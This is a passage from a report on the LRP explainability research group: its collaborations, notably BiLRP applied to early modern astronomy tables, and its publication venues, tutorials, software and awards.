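A collaboration with historians of science had more influence on the method. Matteo Valleriani and Jochen Büttner, of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, wanted to know how mathematical knowledge spread through Europe's universities. They studied the Sacrobosco Collection, which contains 359 editions of astronomy textbooks with about 76,000 pages. Of those pages, 9,793 have numerical tables, which served many of the purposes that formulas serve today.

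The historians needed to know which tables contain the same knowledge. Checking every pair of pages would take about 48 million comparisons, which only a few experts can make. Tables with the same content can look different, because one printer fit the content on a single page and another spread it over nine.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, solved this by training a network to find single digits, so historians did not have to label thousands of pairs. The training required only about 2,500 labelled examples, and the network reached 96% accuracy. The team then combined neighbouring digits into pairs from 00 to 99 and counted how often each pair occurred on a page, applying the old bag-of-words idea to pairs of digits instead of visual words. In a test with known tables, grouping pages by these counts produced groups that were 90% pure, compared with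 64% for features from VGG-16.

An ordinary heatmap can't explain why two pages are similar, because similarity depends on both pages. The team therefore used BiLRP, a second-order version of LRP that assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each page. Suppose we measure similarity by multiplying the two pages' counts for each two-digit sequence and adding up the results. If "25" occurs three times on one page and twice on the other, and the pages share no other sequence, their similarity is 3·2 = 6. BiLRP assigns a relevance of 1 to each of the six possible matches between a "25" on the first page and a "25" on the second. We can draw these matches as lines between the pages.

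The lines showed that the similarity scores depended on the numbers in the tables. The explanations were much harder to interpret with general-purpose networks. BiLRP also revealed a difference between two similar tables. Both give the Sun's position in the zodiac for each day of the year, one for the 16th century and the other for antiquity. The lines between matching numbers showed that the columns were shifted by a fixed number of days. Scholars in Wittenberg had apparently made the ancient version to help students date events in Greek and Latin texts.

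The main historical findings came from grouping the tables, not from the explanations. Since antiquity, scholars had divided the habitable world into seven climate zones, and the voyages of discovery led to a new system with 24. Eberle and colleagues found that the new table didn't displace the old one. The new table spread most widely in books that printed both, so the authority of the old system seems to have helped it. They also identified a rarer table with nine zones, which extended the old system just far enough north to include Wittenberg. BiLRP served as quality control, giving the historians a reason to trust groupings they couldn't check by hand.

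The historians also helped create the tool. Eberle, Montavon and Müller had introduced BiLRP in a 2020 paper with Büttner, Valleriani and another colleague, and the old tables were one of its applications. This is the clearest case of specialists from another field bringing a question that the existing rules couldn't answer.

### Linz, Warsaw and Seoul

Sepp Hochreiter's group at the University of Linz in Austria also contributed to the method. Hochreiter is one of the inventors of the LSTM, a type of recurrent network with gates that the original LRP rules did not cover. In 2019 he and three members of his group wrote the chapter *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* with Arras, Montavon, Müller and Samek. It describes how to pass relevance through an LSTM's gates and memory.

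The Linz group had its own use for this in learning from delayed rewards, the subject of its 2018 paper *RUDDER*. If a game awards 10 points only after the last move, a learning program has to work out which earlier moves earned them. A network can predict the final reward, and dividing that prediction among the moves is the same kind of problem as dividing a classifier's score among pixels.

The chapter appeared in the first of two books on explainable AI that the Berlin researchers edited with colleagues from elsewhere. Samek, Montavon and Müller edited the 2019 book with Lars Kai Hansen and Andrea Vedaldi. Vedaldi had helped develop the gradient maps that competed with LRP, so the book wasn't only for supporters of the Berlin method. Müller and Samek edited the second book, published in 2022, with Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Ruth Fong and Taesup Moon, and this time most of the editors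 were from outside Berlin.

Przemysław Biecek, who works in Warsaw, has mainly written with Samek about the direction of the field. Fraunhofer HHI lists their 2022 overview of explanation methods, a short paper from 2024 and a 2026 preprint, *The Case for Model Science*. Samek gave guest lectures at Warsaw University of Technology in the winter of 2023/24 and advises two Warsaw institutes, the IDEAS Research Institute and the Center for Credible Artificial Intelligence. Other Warsaw researchers, including Karolina Bogacka and Maria Ganzha, worked with him on ReReLRP (2025), which uses LRP to help a network remember earlier tasks while it learns new ones. This is a new use of relevance, but it keeps the original idea of dividing up a score.

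Korea University appears on many of the school's papers because Müller has a post there. In the studies of tumours, gait and astronomy books, he is the only author with a Korean address. The partnership has brought him grants, but nothing in these three papers suggests that a second group in Seoul helped develop the method.

### Auditors and standards bodies

Samek has also worked with institutions that may have to inspect AI systems. Fraunhofer HHI published two white papers with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, and the association of the TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants. The first, *Towards Auditable AI Systems: Current Status and Future Directions* (2021), has 22 authors. The second, subtitled *From Principles to Practice* (2022), has 21, eight of whom also worked on the first.

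Samek is the only LRP author among them. HHI lists both papers under its research on reliable and robust networks rather than its work on explanations. This makes sense because an inspector also has to know whether an attacker can fool a system and how it behaves on unfamiliar data. A heatmap can reveal a fault, such as the coloured square in the tumour images, but one without obvious faults doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. The inspectors gained technical expertise, and HHI gained contact with people who might eventually require explanations from manufacturers, though neither paper is evidence that they already do.

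The link to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, probably came about largely through Thomas Wiegand, HHI's director. He had worked on international video standards since 1995 and co-chaired the projects that developed H.264, one of the most widely used. In 2017 he, Samek and Müller published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in the ITU's journal. The article compares LRP with sensitivity analysis on three classification tasks and calls for more interpretability in AI. It introduced no new method, but it brought LRP to readers who design networks and standards.

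HHI then took part in an ITU focus group on machine learning for future networks, including 5G, and contributed mainly to its working group on data formats and machine learning technologies. The focus group's task was to identify gaps in existing standards for machine learning in communications, which is closer to the department's work on compression and federated learning than to its work on heatmaps. Samek's events included ITU workshops in Geneva and Xi'an in 2018 and, from March 2021, a series on trustworthy AI at the ITU's AI for Good summit.

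## Where did the group publish, and how did others learn and adopt its methods?

The Berlin group published the LRP paper in PLOS ONE, a journal for all the sciences, and many of its later papers in pattern recognition journals, whereas machine learning researchers usually publish their main results at a few large conferences. Other researchers could also learn the method from tutorials, books and free software.

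### Twenty-five papers by venue

The table sorts 25 papers on explainability by where they appeared. They come from the project website that Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin share and from the publication list on Samek's Fraunhofer HHI page. Each paper introduces an explanation method, extends one to a new kind of model or data, tests explanations, or uses them to examine or improve a model. The table leaves out surveys, book chapters, workshop papers, software papers and studies for other sciences. Some other papers would qualify, so the selection is partly a matter of judgement. The table gives dates of final publication, which can be years after the preprint.

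| Venue | 2015–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-science journals | LRP; text documents; Clever Hans | – | – | 3 |
| Pattern-recognition, signal-processing and related engineering journals | Deep Taylor decomposition; tests of heatmaps | Anomaly detection; similarity (BiLRP); graph networks; removing Clever Hans behaviour; artificial test images | Clustering; time series; relevant subspaces; uncertainty | 11 |
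| Machine learning and vision conferences | Watermark on the horses | Choice of rules; transformers | Randomisation tests; AttnLRP; concept directions; attention heads; text generation | 8 |
| Nature Machine Intelligence | – | – | Concept Relevance Propagation; models trained without labels; SemanticLens | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 12 | 25 |

Engineering journals published the most papers, with 11. Four appeared in Pattern Recognition, three in the IEEE's journal on pattern analysis, two in its journal on neural networks and two in Information Fusion. None of these is strictly a signal-processing journal. The group's articles in signal-processing journals were mostly introductions and overviews, such as a 2018 tutorial in Digital Signal Processing and a 2022 article in IEEE Signal Processing Magazine on explaining models that predict quantities.

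Three of the first six papers are in general-science journals, but none of the later 19 are. The group still publishes in such journals, though. Its studies of gait and tumours appeared in Scientific Reports, and its latest software paper came out in PLOS ONE in January 2026.

One of the first six papers appeared at a conference, compared with five of the last 12. Three of those five are about transformers or language models, and journal review can take so long that interest in a model fades before the paper is published. The deep Taylor paper, for example, was online in 2015 but didn't appear in Pattern Recognition until May 2017. Nature Machine Intelligence began only in 2019, too late for the early papers. With so few papers in each period, one or two different choices would noticeably change these proportions.

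### Why so many engineering journals?

Samek came to explainability from signal processing. He presented early work on EEG filters at ICASSP, the main conference on acoustics, speech and signal processing, in 2011 and 2014. The group's first software paper was *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues. It lists Samek and Lapuschkin under HHI's Video Coding and Analytics department.

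Some of the group's early applications also suited engineers better than machine learning researchers. Fraunhofer HHI's *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists 12 papers up to 2017, including an ICASSP paper on recognising human actions in compressed video. Such systems read movement information directly from the compressed file, without fully decoding the pictures. Video coding institutes routinely work on this subject, which is unusual at machine learning conferences.

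LRP's central idea may also have seemed familiar to signal-processing engineers, who routinely break a signal into components that add up to the whole, much as LRP does with a score.

Between 2017 and 2025, Samek was also an associate editor of several of these journals: Pattern Recognition, Digital Signal Processing, PLOS ONE and the IEEE's journal on neural networks. Someone who edits a journal probably thinks of it sooner when he has a paper to submit, though editors don't normally handle their own papers and the LRP paper came out before this period.

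His background can't be the whole explanation, because in 2013 Samek already had a paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Journals also leave more room for long derivations, which the deep Taylor paper needed.

### The tutorials

Between 2017 and 2021 the group taught its methods at nine conference sessions:

| Date | Conference | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | ICASSP, New Orleans | Signal processing |
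| September 2017 | GCPR, Basel | Pattern recognition |
| June 2018 | CVPR, Salt Lake City | Computer vision |
| September 2018 | MICCAI, Granada | Medical imaging |
| October 2018 | ICIP, Athens | Image processing |
| July 2019 | EMBC, Berlin | Biomedical engineering |
| September 2020 | ECML-PKDD, Ghent | Machine learning and data mining |
| June 2021 | Workshop at CVPR, online | Computer vision |
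| July 2021 | Workshop at ICML, online | Machine learning |

The group gave its first six tutorials to people who work with images and signals, many of them in medicine. It did not give one at a general machine learning conference until 2020.

Samek and Müller planned three hours of teaching for the Basel session, for which they prepared the slides *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They began with the difference between interpreting a whole model and explaining one decision. In their example, a drug regulator wants to know which drugs help patients in general, whereas a patient wants to know which drug to take. The tutorial then moved from prototypes to sensitivity analysis, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition.

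The last part covered how to judge and use explanations. In a test on a simple dataset, LRP scored 0.722, sensitivity analysis 0.691 and a random order 0.523. Samek and Müller correctly told participants that LRP's heatmaps were quantitatively better, but LRP's lead over sensitivity analysis was less than a fifth of sensitivity analysis's lead over the random order. They also presented a version of pixel flipping for text, which deletes the most relevant words and measures how fast the classifier's accuracy falls.

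Another example used two classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages by topic. A neural network got 80.19% right, and an SVM that worked from word counts got 80.10%. Samek and Müller asked whether this equal performance meant that the classifiers used the same strategy, then compared the words that each had assigned the most relevance. They also used the horse pictures, which make the same point more memorably.

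Samek and Müller went too far in the tutorial when they wrote that interpretability can ensure that models comply with proposed legislation, citing the EU's data protection regulation. Heatmaps without obvious faults can't guarantee that a model is lawful or safe.

The group put slides from most of its tutorials online, along with videos of some. It also turned the ICASSP tutorial into the 2018 article in Digital Signal Processing, whose second half gives the theory of LRP and practical advice on using it with real data.

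### Learning by trying it out

Newcomers can try LRP online in Fraunhofer HHI's *Explainable AI Demos*. In one, visitors write a digit by hand and see how LRP explains the network's answer. Other demos cover photographs and text. The group also showed demonstrations at CeBIT, a computer trade fair in Hannover, in 2017 and 2018.

TU Berlin hosts a tutorial for programmers on implementing LRP from scratch. It starts with a plain ReLU network for handwritten digits, which is simple enough for a reader to follow every step. It then moves to VGG-16, an image network with many layers that requires choosing between different LRP rules. Sixt and colleagues later used VGG-16 in their criticism.

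Samek also taught at summer schools on deep learning, including in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Since the winter of 2023/24 he has taught a lecture course at TU Berlin called Responsible Artificial Intelligence, with one part in winter and another in summer. A regular course matters more to a research school than a conference tutorial because its students are already at the university and could later write a thesis with the lecturer.

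Younger members of the group now teach as well. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, HHI's list of publications and talks, Dreyer and Achtibat spoke in a 2024 online tutorial series run by the explainable AI centre at KAIST, a South Korean university. They taught explanations based on concepts, whereas earlier teaching had focused on heatmaps.

### Two workshops and two books

The group helped organise a workshop at NIPS in Long Beach in December 2017 called "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?". The group's second major workshop, at ICML in July 2020, was about extending explainable AI beyond deep models and classifiers. Anders and Sun presented at least three of the group's papers there, including one on finding and unlearning misleading patterns in ImageNet.

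Each workshop seems to have led to a book, judging by the titles. Springer published *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (439 pages) in 2019 and *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (397 pages) in 2022.

Members of the group wrote at least six chapters of the first book. One is an overview of LRP for newcomers, which collects the rules that had been scattered over several papers. In another, Montavon compares gradient-based and propagation-based explanations by the formal properties they satisfy. Alber wrote a chapter on how to design explanation software.

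The group contributed less to the second book, with at least three chapters. One is a brief overview of explanation methods in general, with Andreas Holzinger as first author. The others are about models trained without labels and about using relevance to compress networks.

### The software

Standard software for neural networks computes gradients automatically, but a user who wants relevance needs extra code for the propagation rules. The group has published such code since 2016:

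| Package | Published | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| LRP Toolbox | 2016 | Learn LRP from readable code; explain existing Caffe networks |
| iNNvestigate | 2019 | Apply LRP and other methods to Keras networks |
| Zennit | Preprint 2021, journal 2026 | Apply and customise LRP rules in PyTorch |
| CoRelAy | Preprint 2021, journal 2026 | Group and analyse explanations for a whole dataset |
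| ViRelAy | Preprint 2021, journal 2026 | Browse the results in a web browser |
| Quantus | 2023 | Measure the quality of explanations |

*The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* describes the Toolbox's Matlab and Python versions as a playing field for getting to know the algorithm, with readable code. These versions handle only fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer below. For large image networks, the Toolbox has a separate version for Caffe, the package used for the ImageNet network in the LRP paper. Users can load models and data from plain text files or the usual Matlab and Python formats.

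iNNvestigate makes it easy to compare methods. A user can load one network and compute heatmaps with LRP and several of its competitors through the same commands. Without such a package, a researcher might have to combine code from several groups and couldn't be sure whether two heatmaps differed because of the methods or because of the programming.

Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy let a user run an analysis like SpRAy without programming each step. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy groups them and ViRelAy displays the groups for inspection. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on all three, appeared on 2 January 2026, four and a half years after the preprint.

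Quantus evaluates explanations rather than computing a new kind. The user supplies a network, data and a set of explanations, and Quantus scores the explanations by various criteria. Pixel flipping is one of its tests. Different criteria can favour different methods, so the user has to decide which criteria matter.

Achtibat and others released LXT, a PyTorch package that applies the AttnLRP rules to language and vision transformers. The project website also links to separate code for the earlier transformer rules of Ali and colleagues.

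Most of these packages depend on a particular software framework. The Toolbox supported Caffe, iNNvestigate supports Keras, and Zennit supports PyTorch. When researchers moved to a new framework, someone had to program LRP's rules again. This is a disadvantage compared with gradient methods, which can use the gradient calculations built into each framework.

### How widely do others use LRP?

LRP is well known, but LIME and SHAP are better-known explanation methods, partly because they can explain almost any model from its inputs and outputs alone. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which are also widely used, need access to the network, but only to compute ordinary gradients. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at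 a late layer to draw a coarse heatmap. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one.

In an early case of adoption by other researchers, Moritz Böhle, Fabian Eitel, Martin Weygandt and Kerstin Ritter used LRP in 2019 to explain how a deep network recognised Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. They published their own basic version of LRP for PyTorch, two years before the Berlin group released its PyTorch library, Zennit.

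Two years later Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf, from Tel Aviv, built on deep Taylor decomposition to develop a new way to explain transformers, which the original rules didn't cover. They combined relevance with gradients to trace information through the attention layers. Wolf then worked with the Berlin group, co-writing the 2022 paper on transformers with Ali, Montavon and Müller. The three researchers' extension of the method and Wolf's later collaboration are stronger evidence of influence than the use of a finished package.

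Such cases are hard to count because a citation of the LRP paper can come from someone who used the method, someone who mentioned it in a list, or a critic. Sixt and colleagues, for instance, cite LRP to show where some of its rules fail. Many citations must also come from the group itself, since Samek alone lists about 280 journal, conference and workshop papers, although many are on other subjects. He received a Highly Cited Researcher award in 2025, but it covers his work on compression and federated learning as well as explanations.

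Software statistics have similar problems. Download counts can overstate use because automatic systems can download the same package repeatedly, and a download of iNNvestigate doesn't show which of its methods the user wanted. The figures for a copy of a program can understate interest in the original. For example, the *Pytorch-LRP* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes a copy of Böhle's code that has no stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), no further copies and one watcher.

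Even accurate adoption figures for LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP would partly reflect how easy each method is to install and how many kinds of model it supports, so they wouldn't show which one gives the best explanations.

### The awards

The group's papers have won several best-paper awards, but not all of them were for explainability:

| Year | Award | Subject of the paper | About explanations? |
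|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best paper, ICML workshop on visualisation | Analysing and validating a network's predictions | Yes |
| 2019 | Best paper, ICML workshop on compact networks | Compression with DeepCABAC | No |
| 2020 | Pattern Recognition Best Paper Award | Probably deep Taylor decomposition | Yes |
| 2022 | Digital Signal Processing Best Paper Prize | Introduction to interpreting networks | Yes |
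| 2023 | Best short paper at a meeting in Tübingen | Eye movements as concepts for explaining networks | Yes |
| 2025 | IEEE Signal Processing Society Best Paper Award | Measuring image quality | No |
| 2025 | Information Fusion Best Paper Award | Open problems in explainable AI | Yes |

The deep Taylor paper almost certainly won the 2020 award. Samek doesn't name the winner on his page, but this paper is the only Pattern Recognition article he lists from before 2021. He also lists a best-paper award for a 2026 article on blockchain and AI.

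The article based on the ICASSP tutorial won the Digital Signal Processing prize, which BIFOLD says is for research from the previous five years. The article is mainly an introduction to existing methods, so the journal in effect rewarded the group's teaching.

Samek and Müller are among the winners of the IEEE award, which recognizes work on image quality assessment rather than LRP. BIFOLD's *Best Paper Award for groundbreaking work on image quality assessment* describes a network, developed under Sebastian Bosse at HHI, that estimates how good a picture looks to people. A streaming service could use it to check how much compression has degraded a film.

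The Information Fusion award went to a manifesto listing 28 open problems, from explaining language models to testing whether explanations help people. Fraunhofer HHI reports that 27 researchers wrote it, but its publication list names only 19. Samek was one of many authors from different institutions, and the award reflects his standing in the field more than it reflects LRP.

None of these awards was for the LRP paper itself.
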